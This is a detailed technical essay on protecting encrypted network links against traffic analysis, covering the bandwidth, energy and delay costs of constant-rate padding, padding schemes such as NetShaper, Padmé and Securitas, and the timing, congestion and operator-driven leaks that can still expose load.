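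Google also charges both a fixed fee and a per-gigabyte rate for Cross-Cloud Interconnect, its dedicated links to other companies' clouds. In *Understanding Cross-Cloud Interconnects*, Eliav, Keslassy and colleagues (2026) compared these links with ordinary encrypted tunnels, which have a lower fixed fee but usually cost more per gigabyte. They designed a program that switches between the two as demand changes. In simulations based on mobile-phone traffic, it cut costs by an average factor of 1.8 at the traffic levels where either option alone would cost the same. A customer who wants to hide demand must give up this saving, because an eavesdropper could notice when the dedicated link came into use.

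Short speed tests can overstate what a connection can sustain. In the same study, a virtual network card rated at 2 gigabits per second carried 4.16 for a minute, but on longer runs between clouds, speeds generally settled at the rated capacity after three to five minutes. An operator should therefore base C on the sustained speed. The dedicated 10-gigabit link never exceeded its rating, and after headers it delivered about 5 per cent less than that.

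On a shared packet network, cover traffic takes capacity that other customers could have used. Carriers can sell more access capacity than their shared links could carry at once, because customers rarely all send at the same time. Suppose 40 customers each have a 100-gigabit access line and send an average of 10 gigabits per second. A shared link of 1,000 gigabits per second can carry their combined average of 400. If all 40 filled their lines with cover traffic, they would need 4,000. The carrier would have to build a link four times as large and recover the cost from its customers, or everyone's service would get worse.

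An organisation that runs constant-rate tunnels over its own shared network faces the same problem internally. Hopps expects some operators to give the tunnel priority over all other traffic. This protects the sending schedule, but it also puts dummy packets ahead of other departments' real data. In what Hopps expects to be a typical case, all traffic between two sites goes through the tunnel, so there is no other traffic to slow down.

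### Connecting ten sites

Organisations with many sites lose more, because they have to divide each site's capacity in advance. Suppose ten sites each have a 100-gigabit line into a network that guarantees them the bandwidth, and each has a direct tunnel to the other nine. If all the tunnels run at the same constant rate, each gets

100 ÷ 9 = 11.1 gigabits per second.

A site that wants to send one terabyte to a single partner can use only that partner's tunnel, so the transfer takes 12 minutes instead of 80 seconds. Meanwhile the other eight tunnels may carry only dummies. The operator could give busy pairs a larger fixed share, such as 50 gigabits per second for one partner and 6.25 for each of the other eight, but the shares would reveal which pairs it expected to be busy.

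A hub avoids the division because each site runs one 100-gigabit tunnel to a central gateway. The gateway decrypts the packets, reads their destinations and encrypts them again for the next tunnel.

| | Direct tunnels | Hub at a separate location |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way tunnels | 45 | 10 |
| Most that one site can send another | 11.1 gigabits per second | 100 gigabits per second |
| Time to send one terabyte | 12 minutes | 80 seconds |
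| Hub capacity needed in each direction | None | 1,000 gigabits per second |
| Total traffic on all tunnels | 1,000 gigabits per second | 2,000 gigabits per second |

The hub layout sends twice as much traffic because every packet makes two trips. If each site sends an average of 25 gigabits per second, direct tunnels carry three bits of cover for every bit delivered, while the hub layout carries six. The hub can also add a lot of delay. If London and Paris communicate through a hub in New York, light takes at least 55 milliseconds to cover the distance instead of about two.

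A failure at the hub cuts off every site. Anyone who breaks into the hub can see the whole traffic pattern, and can also read the data unless the sites have encrypted it separately. Two sites sending at full speed to a third would have to share its 100-gigabit tunnel.

The sites could instead keep their direct tunnels and relay traffic for one another. A site could then send 11.1 gigabits per second directly to its partner and the same amount through each of the other eight sites, for a total of 100. This needs no hub and leaves the rate of every tunnel unchanged. But each relayed packet uses capacity in two tunnels, so relaying works best when the other sites have little real traffic to send.

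With leased wavelengths, the choice is mostly about how many to buy. Linking every pair directly takes 45 wavelengths and gives each pair a full 100 gigabits per second. A hub needs ten, or nine if one of the sites serves as the hub.

### How full are real links?

Public data suggest that many networks have plenty of spare capacity for cover traffic. A Data Centre Solutions trade-press article on TeleGeography's research, *Global Internet bandwidth rose by 28% in 2022, nearing 1 Pbps*, put average utilisation of international internet capacity at 26 per cent and peak utilisation at 45 per cent in both 2021 and 2022. Brodsky's *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (2026) reports that traffic then grew by 24 per cent a year until 2026 and capacity by 23 per cent. Average utilisation in 2026 should therefore be about 27 per cent.

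Research networks can be much emptier. In *A Sleep Study for ISP Networks*, Röllin, Jacob and Vanbever (2024) examined load on the internal links of two networks that connect universities and research institutes, Switch in Switzerland and SURF in the Netherlands.

| Network | Average utilisation | Bits of cover per real bit if every link ran full |
|---|---|---|
| International internet capacity, 2022 | 26% | 2.8 |
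| Switch, 2023–24 | 2.1% | 47 |
| SURF, 2024 | 1.2% | 82 |

The last column assumes that C is the full speed of the line. An operator with a nearly empty link could choose a much lower rate. On a typical Switch link, a constant stream at a tenth of the line's speed would have a utilisation of 21 per cent and send about four bits of cover per real bit. However, bursts would take ten times as long to send as at full speed.

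Some of the spare capacity exists because operators upgrade links before they fill up. In *Bottlenecks and link upgrades* (2020), a discussion on the NANOG mailing list for network engineers, one operator described starting upgrades at 50 per cent utilisation and aiming to finish by 70 per cent. An operator who runs a link at a constant rate can follow the same rule, but has to measure real traffic before it enters the tunnel because padding makes the link always look full.

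Daily peaks account for some of the rest. For *Five Blind Men and the Internet*, Kirci, Mishra and Vanbever (2025) collected traffic statistics from 472 internet exchanges, where networks pass traffic to one another. By late 2024, the combined traffic averaged 200 terabits per second and peaked at about 300. A single constant-rate link that carried all of it and ran at exactly the peak rate would have a utilisation of 67 per cent. One organisation's traffic usually varies more than the total from so many networks, so its link would probably have lower utilisation unless some of its data could wait.

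The private networks of the largest cloud companies may be very different. The figures Meier and colleagues reported for nearly full links at Google and Microsoft come from older papers, and there seem to be no public figures for 2025 or 2026. The missing figures would cover a large part of the world's traffic, since TeleGeography estimates that content and cloud companies accounted for almost three quarters of international bandwidth demand in 2024. If the cloud companies' links are still about 95 per cent full, running them at a constant rate would need only about 0.05 bits of cover traffic per real bit.

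### Equipment and energy

The encryption equipment has to handle C bits per second, even if the real traffic averages much less. This makes little difference to optical equipment that already encrypts the whole line. At 25 per cent utilisation, a gateway that encrypts in software has to process four times as much data, and so does the gateway that decrypts it. Ditto needs extra switch ports instead, about three for each protected link.

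Network switches use little extra energy to carry cover traffic, because they draw most of their power even when idle. El-Zahr and Zilberman, in *From Measurement to Emissions*, measured three switches from different manufacturers, each with 32 ports of 100 gigabits per second. They fitted a formula for each switch:

power = idle power + α × throughput + β × packets per second.

A 100-gigabit stream of 1,500-byte packets carries 0.1 terabits and about 8.1 million packets per second. Putting those numbers into the formula gives the last column below.

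| Switch | Idle power (watts) | α (watts per terabit per second) | β (watts per million packets per second) | Extra power for the stream (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134.1 | 10.69 | 0.0054 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 181.6 | 5.16 | 0.0038 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 235.9 | 16.56 | 0.0441 | 2.0 |

Even if the stream were all dummy traffic, it would raise each switch's power use by less than 1 per cent of its idle power. Over a year, the least efficient switch would use about 18 extra kilowatt-hours for each direction of traffic. These figures cover only the switches, not encryption or the equipment along the fibre.

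A larger increase in energy use may come from keeping on links that the operator could otherwise turn off. A constant-rate link has to stay on, because turning it off when demand is low would reveal the low demand. Röllin and colleagues tested a program that turns off lightly used links and moves their traffic elsewhere. On recorded traffic, it could keep an average of 36 per cent of Switch's links and 38 per cent of SURF's turned off, with only rare congestion.

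The extra energy that constant-rate traffic uses compared with variable traffic could grow if manufacturers make equipment whose power use follows its load more closely. Röllin, Jacob and Vanbever (2025) found that the network in a production machine-learning cluster used 12 per cent of the power. They estimated that making the network's power use follow load as closely as the computing equipment's does would save almost 9 per cent of the cluster's energy. The savings may differ for links between sites, but a link that always runs at full rate would save little energy with such equipment.

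## Can varying the rate cut the cost without leaking?

An operator whose traffic rises and falls can send less cover traffic by varying the link's rate. The information this leaks depends on how the gateway chooses the rate, and the safest choice is a schedule fixed in advance.

### Timetables

Chen, Barrera and colleagues (2018), in *TARANET*, designed a network in which routers help to hide who is communicating with whom. Neighbouring routers run the encrypted link between them at a constant rate and drop any packets that exceed it. To save bandwidth, they can agree on a timetable of rates instead, since traffic at a given hour often resembles traffic at the same hour on other days. The rate for each period is

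rate = past average + k × past standard deviation,

where the administrators choose k to allow for busier days than usual.

Suppose an office is open for 50 hours a week and its administrators set k to 3. The figures are in gigabits per second.

| | Working hours | Nights and weekends |
|---|---|---|
| Average load | 40 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 5 |
| Scheduled rate | 70 | 20 |

Averaged over the week, the link sends 35 gigabits per second, half as much as it would at a constant 70. Cover traffic falls from 3.5 bits per real bit to 1.3. But large transfers at night take longer. One terabyte sent alongside the usual night traffic takes about nine minutes instead of two.

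Once the timetable is fixed, the gateway sends the same packets whatever arrives that day. If S is the timetable, X the day's real traffic and Y the eavesdropper's recording, then

P(Y = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Y = y | S = s).

An eavesdropper who already knows the timetable therefore learns nothing more by watching the link. The timetable reveals the office's usual hours, but not whether today's traffic is unusual.

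The timetable can also reveal past traffic when the operator updates it. Suppose the operator recalculates the night rates every 20 nights, and on one of those nights a transfer fills the link for an hour. The average for that hour rises from 5 to 5.75 and the standard deviation from 5 to about 5.9, so the new rate is about 23 instead of 20. An eavesdropper can tell from the change that something unusual happened at that hour in the past 20 nights. Raising the rate by hand before a large transfer would be worse, because it would give advance warning. An operator can avoid both problems by basing the timetable on office hours and not changing it.

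### Adding noise to the queue

Sabzi and colleagues let NetShaper adjust to demand as it changes, and limit the resulting leak with differential privacy, a technique first developed for publishing statistics from a database without exposing any one record. The gateway holds outgoing data in a queue and repeats three steps:

1. Every T seconds, it measures the number of bytes in the queue.
2. It adds a random number, which is equally likely to be positive or negative and is usually close to zero.
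3. It sends the resulting number of bytes, within a minimum of zero and a set maximum.

If the random number is positive, the gateway makes up the difference with dummy bytes. If it is negative, the gateway holds some of the real data until the next interval.

The guarantee covers any two streams of traffic, A and B, that differ by at most Δ bytes in every window of W seconds. For any set R of possible recordings,

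P(recording in R | A) ≤ e^ε × P(recording in R | B) + δ,

and the same holds with A and B swapped. If ε and δ were both zero, the recording would be equally likely under either stream and the eavesdropper would learn nothing about which one it was. With ε = 1, any recording is at most about 2.7 times as likely under one stream as under the other, apart from a small probability δ that this limit fails. The researchers set δ to one in a million.

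For a single measurement, the noise needs a standard deviation of

σ = (Δ ÷ ε) × √(2 ln(1.25 ÷ δ)),

so halving ε doubles the noise. Each further measurement gives the eavesdropper more evidence, and the total ε grows. For video, Sabzi and colleagues measured the queue once a second and chose the noise so that ε was 1 over five seconds. The last column of the table follows from their totals.

| Time watched | Measurements | Total ε | Limit on the ratio, e^ε |
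|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 5 minutes | 300 | 8.92 | About 7,500 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 38.8 | About 70,000 trillion |

After an hour, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, so it is of little use for a link between two offices, which runs for years. It only sets an upper limit on what an attacker could learn, and a real attacker may learn far less.

The researchers also retrained their two video classifiers on traffic that NetShaper had shaped. Even the better one failed at ε = 1,000, although the researchers consider 200 already too large for a meaningful guarantee. Over four measurements, ε = 200 needs noise with a standard deviation of less than 0.3 megabytes. A setting with a meaningful guarantee, ε = 1, needs 18 megabytes, at least 60 times as much. The case for using less noise therefore depends on the failure of two particular classifiers.

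### What NetShaper costs

Sabzi and colleagues report that NetShaper's bandwidth overhead was about a thousandth of a constant-rate link's. But they set the constant rate high enough for 1,000 viewers, however few were watching. The result would be different if the constant rate were set for the actual number of viewers.

For a single viewer, a constant rate uses less bandwidth than NetShaper with ε = 1 and is safer. The viewer needs at most 1.7 megabytes every five seconds, so a constant-rate link would send 0.34 megabytes per second. NetShaper may send up to 1.7 megabytes each second for that viewer. Its noise is far larger than that, so in most intervals it sends either nothing or the maximum, which averages about 0.85 megabytes per second.

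NetShaper is much more efficient with many viewers, because the noise doesn't grow with their number. A typical video in the test collection runs at about 0.1 megabytes per second, so 1,000 viewers need about 100 megabytes per second. Noise with a standard deviation of 18 megabytes adds an average of about 7 megabytes of cover traffic per second, or 0.07 bits per real bit. A constant-rate link for 1,000 viewers would send 340 megabytes per second in total, with 2.4 bits of cover per real bit.

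By default, however, the maximum amount NetShaper may send rises with the number of active connections, so an eavesdropper can learn that number. A fixed maximum hides the number but adds a lot of dummy traffic when few people are connected.

The delay depends mainly on the interval between measurements. With 128 clients, Sabzi and colleagues measured these average response times, in milliseconds:

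| Interval | 1.4-kilobyte response | 1.4-megabyte response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 41 |
| 50 | 51 | 77 |
| 100 | 77 | 127 |

Most people would hardly notice these delays on a web page, and video segments arrived well within the five seconds each takes to play. The gateway carried traffic at about 88 per cent of a 10-gigabit line's capacity.

NetShaper is much less suitable for hiding a very large transfer. It sets Δ to 2.5 megabytes, which covers 99 per cent of the differences between the videos in its tests. A 100-gigabit link that goes from idle to full sends 62.5 gigabytes in five seconds, 25,000 times Δ. If the operator raised Δ to 62.5 gigabytes, the noise added to each measurement would have a standard deviation of about 450 gigabytes. The link can send only 12.5 gigabytes per second, so the gateway would switch at random between silence and full speed, averaging about 50 gigabits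 per second. Sending at a constant 50 gigabits per second would use the same bandwidth and hide the traffic completely.

### Cheap padding for web browsing

Researchers have tested lower-overhead methods most thoroughly on web browsing, where the attacker tries to identify a site from its encrypted packets. Hiding packet sizes is not enough to prevent this. *An Efficient Web Traffic Defence Against Timing-Analysis Attacks* (Feghhi and Leith, 2016) cites an attack that identified more than 90 per cent of pages from packet timing alone.

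One early defence, BuFLO, sends packets of equal size at a constant rate while a page loads, for at least a minimum time. Pages that take longer than the minimum still reveal their length. According to Feghhi and Leith, BuFLO more than doubles the traffic and makes pages take two to three times as long to load. A later version, Tamaraw, stops only at multiples of a set length, so pages of similar length look the same. This provably limits an attacker's accuracy, but it adds a lot of traffic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Minos*, put the increase at 199 per cent. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, give 135 per cent, with 78 per cent more delay, for a test on Tor, a network that relays users' traffic to hide their identities.

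Feghhi and Leith reduced the overhead by sharing the padding among everyone using a tunnel. When someone opens a page, the gateway starts a fixed pattern of evenly spaced packets. If the page takes longer than the pattern lasts, the gateway starts another, and if data arrives too fast for one pattern, it runs two at once. To an eavesdropper, one large page can therefore look the same as several small ones. Dummy packets typically made up less than 20 per cent of the traffic on lightly loaded links and almost none on busy ones, and the added delay stayed below 100 milliseconds. But an eavesdropper can still count the patterns, which reveals the total load in steps of one pattern.

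*Pacer*, by Mehta, Alzayat and colleagues, also uses traffic patterns that don't depend on the secret. When Sabzi and colleagues applied this method to a medical website, they padded every page to 147 kilobytes, the size of the largest. Pacer doesn't shape the requests, and the server responds only when someone requests a page, so an eavesdropper can still see when people use the site.

The defences with the lowest overhead add dummy packets without enforcing any pattern. WTF-PAD inserts them in gaps between real packets, using about half as much extra traffic as BuFLO. FRONT concentrates them near the start of a page load, where the traffic is most distinctive. WTF-PAD worked against the classifiers of its day, but Liu and colleagues report that deep-learning attacks have since reached over 90 per cent accuracy against defences of this kind. Anyone who recorded the padded traffic earlier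 could analyse it with these newer classifiers.

### Learned obfuscation

Securitas, Xie and colleagues' alternative to Ditto, uses machine learning to choose where small changes to the traffic will most reduce a classifier's accuracy. It runs on a switch between the user and a commercial VPN. The switch splits some outgoing packets in two and inserts small fake packets after others. Each fake packet has a low "time to live", a counter that every router reduces by one. The fake packets pass through the encrypted tunnel to the VPN server, and routers beyond it discard them when the counter reaches zero. Some of those routers send back error messages, which add a little noise to the incoming traffic.

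The researchers trained a neural network to choose which packets to alter, rewarding it for fooling a stand-in classifier, adding little traffic and making the result look different from the original. They then tested its choices against three classifiers for each of three tasks.

| What the attacker tries to identify | Random guess | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with Securitas | Extra traffic |
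|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 websites | 1% | 99% | 2–4% | 3.3% |
| One of 7 smart-home devices | 14% | 83–90% | 23–26% | 4.2% |
| One of 7 types of application | 14% | 73–80% | 17–38% | 6.2% |

On a 100-gigabit test link, Securitas carried 95.7 gigabits per second of real traffic, compared with 72.1 for Ditto. In one example from tests on the live internet, a page took 0.15 seconds longer to load.

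The accuracy figures probably overstate how well Securitas works, because the classifiers seem to have trained only on undisguised traffic. In the same tests, WTF-PAD cut the accuracy of Deep Fingerprinting from 99 to 19 per cent. Meier and colleagues tried the same classifier against Ditto. But Wang and colleagues cite the work that introduced Deep Fingerprinting as evidence that WTF-PAD fails against deep learning. The results probably differ because an attacker who trains on padded traffic learns to identify it despite the padding.

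Xie and colleagues argue that retraining against Securitas would be impractical because the attacker would have to try a huge number of secret settings. They don't report testing this in the main paper. The argument also fails if the eavesdropper knows those settings.

Securitas's designers acknowledge that it doesn't handle attacks based on bursts or on average packet size over a period. It can't hide volume either, because it adds only 3 to 6 per cent extra traffic, so a one-terabyte transfer would still look like about one terabyte.

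### Padding the size of a whole transfer

An operator who accepts that an eavesdropper will notice a transfer may still want to hide its exact size, which can identify a particular file. The simplest method is to pad every file to the next power of two in size. This leaves very few possible sizes but can almost double a file's size. Nikitin and colleagues proposed Padmé, a rule that adds less padding, in *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (2019).

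Padmé works like rounding to a few significant figures, but in binary. For a file of L bytes, it calculates

E = log₂ L, rounded down

S = log₂ E, rounded down, plus 1

and rounds L up to a multiple of 2^(E − S). Larger files therefore get larger steps, though the steps shrink as a share of the file. The padding never adds more than about 12 per cent.

For a file of 2 terabytes, or 2 × 10¹² bytes, log₂ L is about 40.9, so E is 40. Log₂ 40 is about 5.3, so S is 6. The file must therefore grow to a multiple of 2³⁴ bytes, or about 17.2 gigabytes. The next multiple is the 117th:

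117 × 2³⁴ = 2,010,044,694,528 bytes.

The file grows by about 10 gigabytes, or 0.5 per cent. At worst, a file of about this size grows by less than 1 per cent.

An eavesdropper who measures the padded file can tell only that the original was between about 1,993 and 2,010 gigabytes. For files up to 2.2 terabytes, Padmé leaves about 1,260 possible lengths, so a padded length reveals at most 10.3 bits of information, compared with up to 41 for an exact byte count. Padding helps if many files share the same padded length, but if an organisation has only one file of around 2 terabytes, the padded size still identifies it.

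### The least a limited budget can leak

Simon, Petrui and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Information Leakage under Padding Constraints*, worked out how to do better when the operator knows all the files in advance. They let each file grow to at most c times its size and look for the padding that leaks least. Their main measure of leakage is based on how often an attacker with a single guess would identify the file. If all n files are equally popular and each always gets the same padding,

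chance of a correct guess = number of different padded sizes ÷ n.

Suppose a server has files of 10, 11, 12 and 20 megabytes. Without padding, every size is unique, so the attacker can always identify the file. If c is 1.2, the server can pad the first three to 12 megabytes, which leaves two sizes and cuts the attacker's chance of identifying the file to 50 per cent. If c is 2, it can pad them to 20 megabytes, so all four files are the same size and the chance falls to 25 per cent, the same as guessing blindly.

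Simon and colleagues proved that the server can always achieve the minimum leakage by padding files only to the sizes of other files in the collection. But those sizes may identify the server, so Simon and colleagues suggest that servers agree on a shared list of sizes.

The budget also prevents two files from looking the same if one is more than c times the size of the other, because the smaller can't be padded enough. Making a 2-gigabyte file look like a 2-terabyte one takes c = 1,000. No value of c can make an idle hour look like a busy one, because an idle hour sends no data and any multiple of zero is zero.

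### Is some leakage inevitable?

Liu and colleagues make a broader claim, that any encrypted network designed mainly for efficiency must leak something about what its users are doing. Their proof compares two activities, such as visiting two websites, using some measure of the traffic, such as the number of bytes sent in ten seconds. It depends on four quantities:

- D is the difference between the two activities' averages on this measure before encryption.
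- b is an upper limit on how much encryption, padding and the network alter the traffic pattern on average.
- s is the most the measure can change for each unit of alteration.
- r is the share of any remaining difference that the eavesdropper's equipment can detect.

If the two activities are equally likely, the recording reveals at least

[1 ÷ (2 ln 2)] × [r(D − 2sb) ÷ 2]² bits

about which one took place. In the researchers' example, r is 0.8, D is 1 and sb is 0.2. The minimum is then about 0.04 bits, which sounds negligible, but the best possible classifier would be right at least 62 per cent of the time instead of 50. If the eavesdropper can record the same activity many times, and the recordings are independent, its error rate falls exponentially towards zero.

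The proof works only if b is less than D ÷ 2s, which means the alterations are too small to cancel the original difference. A truly constant-rate link never meets this condition. Its recordings look the same for both activities, so the measure's average on the wire must be the same for both. To equalize two averages that are D apart, the gateway must shift at least one by D ÷ 2 or more. It can shift an average by at most sb, so b must be at least D ÷ 2s.

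For example, suppose one activity uses 10 per cent of a link and another uses 90 per cent. If we measure the share of the link in use and set s = 1, the theorem applies only if the gateway changes that share by less than 40 percentage points on average. A link that always runs full raises the first activity's share from 10 to 100 per cent, a change of 90 points, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a leak.

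Liu and colleagues would object that such a link is inefficient. They argue that applications would become useless if they all had to send at the same constant rate, and they regard defences that more than double the traffic as impractical. The first objection doesn't apply to a tunnel, because the applications can send as usual while the gateways do the padding. The second is reasonable for Tor, where users share limited capacity, but much weaker for a leased line, where filling idle time costs nothing extra.

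The theorem does apply to defences that add little padding. If one activity sends twice as much data as another and padding adds only 6 per cent, most of the difference in volume remains, and an eavesdropper who can measure volume will learn something however the gateway places the padding.

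## How can a constant-rate link still leak?

A constant-rate link hides its load only if the load does not affect how or when the gateway sends packets. The link can leak even when the packets are all the same size and the schedule looks steady. A busy gateway may send slightly late, congestion may slow the tunnel, or an operator may raise the rate because a busy week is coming.

### A clock that runs late under load

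Fu, Graham and colleagues (2003), in *On Effectiveness of Link Padding for Statistical Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested constant-rate padding with two Linux computers as gateways. A timer in the sending gateway released one encrypted packet, real or dummy, every 10 milliseconds, or 100 per second, all the same size. Real packets reached the gateway at random times, averaging either 10 or 40 per second. The attacker had to determine which average rate was in use, and random guessing would be right half the time.

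The attacker practised on a copy of the system with known loads, then recorded the link and computed a single statistic from the gaps between packets. The average gap didn't help, because it was 10 milliseconds at both loads. The variance of the gaps worked much better, and so did their entropy, which measures how widely they spread across the bins of a histogram. (If kᵢ of n gaps fall in bin i, the entropy is −Σ (kᵢ/n) × log(kᵢ/n).) With 1,000 packets, or ten seconds of traffic, the attacker could use either measure to identify the load almost every time.

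The leak came from the way a computer handles incoming packets. When a real packet arrived from inside the site, the network card interrupted the processor, which had to handle the packet before responding to the timer. The next outgoing packet could then leave a few microseconds late. This happened more often at 40 real packets per second than at 10, so the gaps between outgoing packets varied more at the higher rate. The researchers used a version of Linux built for precise timing, but they reached the same conclusions with standard Linux.

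In a follow-up, Fu, Graham and colleagues (2003), in *Analytical and Empirical Analysis of Countermeasures to Traffic Analysis Attacks*, worked out how many packets the attacker needs. Let r be the variance of the gaps at the higher load divided by the variance at the lower load. An attacker who measures the variance of n gaps is right with a probability of about

1 − C ÷ (n − 1), where

C = 1 ÷ [2(1 − ln r ÷ (r − 1))²] + 1 ÷ [2(r ln r ÷ (r − 1) − 1)²],

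and never less than 50 per cent. The table applies the formula to three values of r. The last column uses the packet rate of a full 100-gigabit link with 1,500-byte packets.

| r | Packets needed for 99% accuracy | Time at 100 packets per second | Time at 8.1 million packets per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 870 | 9 seconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 1.1 | 44,000 | 7 minutes | 5 milliseconds |
| 1.01 | 4 million | 11 hours | 0.5 seconds |

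A fast link therefore needs a much steadier clock than a slow one, because the eavesdropper collects so many more gaps.

Other traffic along the route adds random delays, which bring r closer to 1 but give only limited protection. In the laboratory, an attacker using entropy still reached about 70 per cent accuracy from 1,000 packets when the shared line was 40 per cent full. Across the Texas A&M campus network, accuracy stayed high for nearly all of a 24-hour recording. Accuracy was lower on the 15-router path between Ohio State University and Texas A&M, but still exceeded 65 per cent in quiet periods such as two in the morning. Someone who taps the line right beside the sending gateway avoids these delays.

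The researchers' remedy was to make the gaps irregular on purpose. The gateway draws each interval at random from a bell curve centred on 10 milliseconds, without regard to its queue. To see why this works, suppose the disturbance has a standard deviation of 3 microseconds at the lower load and 5 at the higher. With a regular timer, r is 25 ÷ 9, or about 2.8. If the timer's own intervals have a standard deviation of 1,000 microseconds,

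r = (1,000,000 + 25) ÷ (1,000,000 + 9) = 1.000016.

Fu and colleagues estimated that with this much randomness, the attacker would need more than 100 billion packets for 99 per cent accuracy. At 100 packets per second, that is over 30 years of traffic. When they tested a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds, all three measures did about as well as guessing. That setting raises the average wait for the next slot only from 5 milliseconds to 5.2.

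The random intervals hide the disturbance but don't remove it, so they have to be unpredictable and adjustable in fine steps. If the software could set its timer only in steps of 100 microseconds, an attacker could subtract the nearest multiple of 100 from each gap and study the disturbance that was left.

Random gaps are also impossible on a line that sends packets back to back, so designers have to keep the real traffic from disturbing the sending clock in the first place. Mehta and colleagues run Pacer's sending schedule in a separate part of the server's software and mask its processing delays, so that the delays don't affect when packets leave. Masking adds a lot of overhead if a few delays are much longer than the rest, so Pacer spreads the overhead by sending packets in batches.

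In Ditto, a switch's hardware schedules the packets, and the gaps between them looked almost the same at every load. But Meier and colleagues compared the curves by eye, using timestamps from another switch instead of a calibrated instrument on the line. They calculated that an attacker whose clock was accurate to within 3.2 nanoseconds couldn't tell 92 to 97 per cent of the gaps apart. That leaves at least 3 per cent, or about 240,000 gaps per second on a full link with 1,500-byte packets. If those gaps depended even slightly on the load, an attacker could probably detect the difference by averaging over enough of them. In the 2003 experiments, the two curves looked very similar, but ten seconds of traffic was enough to tell them apart.

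### When congestion changes the rate

According to Hopps, the changing rate of a congestion-controlled IP-TFS tunnel is harmless only if the traffic inside doesn't affect the congestion. Padding usually ensures this, because the tunnel puts the same load on the network whether its packets carry real data or padding. Mehta and colleagues make the same argument for Pacer, where congestion depends only on the disguised traffic and other users' traffic.

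The argument fails if real traffic leaves the tunnel and then competes with the tunnel for the same line. Suppose site B has an outgoing line of 1 gigabit per second, and its tunnel to site A takes 600 megabits of that. Sometimes site A sends a backup through the tunnel to site B, which forwards it to a cloud store at 500 megabits per second over the same outgoing line. This overloads the line, so it drops packets and the tunnel slows down. An eavesdropper on the tunnel can work out from the slowdowns when the backups run.

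A receiving gateway can cause a similar leak if it drops more packets when it is busy. Suppose it drops one outer packet per million when the tunnel carries only padding and four per million when it has real data to unpack. The sender can't distinguish these losses from congestion. In the standard's example formula, the sending rate is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ √p when the loss rate p is small, so quadrupling the loss rate halves the sending rate.

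Flow control needs more care than congestion control. It lets a receiving computer signal the sender to pause when an application isn't reading data fast enough, so it depends directly on what the application is doing. Mehta and colleagues therefore require that it never alter the outer traffic.

In constant-rate mode, neither the forwarded backup nor the busy gateway would change the tunnel's rate. An operator who can't guarantee the bandwidth for that mode could at least put the backup on a separate line and buy gateways with spare processing power.

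Routers can also signal congestion without dropping packets, by marking two bits in the outer header called ECN (explicit congestion notification). If the operator has enabled ECN, the receiving gateway counts a marked packet as lost and reports it to the sender. IPsec doesn't protect these bits, so Hopps warns that they may form a covert channel, a hidden way to pass information, and recommends leaving ECN off by default. Malware that controlled both bits on a tunnel sending 25,000 packets per second could pass up to 50,000 bits per second to an eavesdropper. Under the standard, the sending gateway should set the outer bits to a fixed value instead of copying them from inner packets, so that computers inside the site can't set them through the packets they send.

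### When operators change the rate

Even a perfect gateway leaks information if its operators adjust it to fit their plans. Seaman notes that a privacy channel on Ethernet reduces exposure only if nobody changes its frame size and interval to suit "current application requirements". The timeline below shows what an eavesdropper could infer from a month of such adjustments.

| Date | What the operator does | Rate on the line (gigabits per second) | What the eavesdropper can infer |
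|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Runs the link as usual | 10 | Nothing about the load |
| 5 March | Raises the rate for a planned transfer | 40 | A large transfer is probably coming |
| 8–10 March | Sends the data | 40 | Nothing new, not even the days of the transfer |
| 12 March | Restores the usual rate | 10 | The transfer has probably finished |
| 20 March | Turns off dummy packets over a holiday to save money | 0 to 2 | The operator expects little traffic, and the real pattern is visible |
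| 27 March | Turns them on again | 10 | The holiday is over |

The padding worked from 8 to 10 March, but by then the eavesdropper had had three days' warning. The eavesdropper can also use the rate to roughly estimate the size of the transfer. In the seven days from 5 to 12 March, the link could carry 3,024 terabytes, compared with 756 at the usual rate. The eavesdropper can guess that the operator had more than 756 terabytes to send, or was in a hurry.

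To avoid this, the operator can choose a rate high enough for the largest transfer it expects and keep it fixed. If demand outgrows the link, the operator can wait to upgrade until a date it set long in advance, such as the first of January. Turning protection off for a quiet week is a poor way to save money, because it also shows the eavesdropper what ordinary background traffic looks like.

Traffic that bypasses the tunnel can also reveal demand. Suppose a 10-gigabit tunnel is full and the gateway automatically sends the excess over an ordinary encrypted connection. An eavesdropper can see the second connection carry traffic whenever demand exceeds 10 gigabits per second, and can measure the excess. Letting the excess wait, or running the second connection at a constant rate too, would be safer.

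Treating some kinds of traffic differently from others can cause similar leaks on Ethernet. IEEE's *MAC Privacy protection in Systems* (2020), a draft of the standard's chapter on equipment, warns that selective protection can reveal changes in the protected traffic. Partly for that reason, the draft limits each device to two privacy channels. It also notes that if a device changes its own visible address, the timing must not depend on the traffic.

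Operators can also reveal the traffic pattern through their monitoring tools. *A YANG Data Model for IP Traffic Flow Security* (Fedyk and Hopps, 2023) defines a standard way to configure IP-TFS gateways and read their counters. The counters include the number of real bytes sent and the number of packets that contained only padding. Someone who could read them once a minute could reconstruct the real load without tapping the link. Fedyk and Hopps therefore recommend restricting access to the counters and to the settings that turn IP-TFS on or choose its mode. The same caution should apply to alerts. If a gateway sends an unpadded message to the control room whenever real traffic passes 80 per cent of capacity, the message alone reveals that the link is busy.

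### Probing, delaying and dropping

Instead of watching the tunnel's packets, an attacker can send the gateway pings, the short test messages that most network devices answer, and time the replies. Fu, Graham and colleagues tested this in *Active Traffic Analysis Attacks and Countermeasures* on a gateway that already used their randomised timer, with a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds. Real packets from inside the site again had priority for the processor, so replies took longer and varied more when the load was higher. With about 800 pings, the attacker could tell 10 real packets per second from 40 every time. When other traffic filled about 30 per cent of the line, the entropy of the reply times still gave around 80 per cent accuracy.

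The simplest remedy is to turn off ping replies, but administrators use them to check that a gateway is working. The researchers instead delayed each reply by a random time averaging 10 milliseconds, which brought accuracy down to about 50 per cent.

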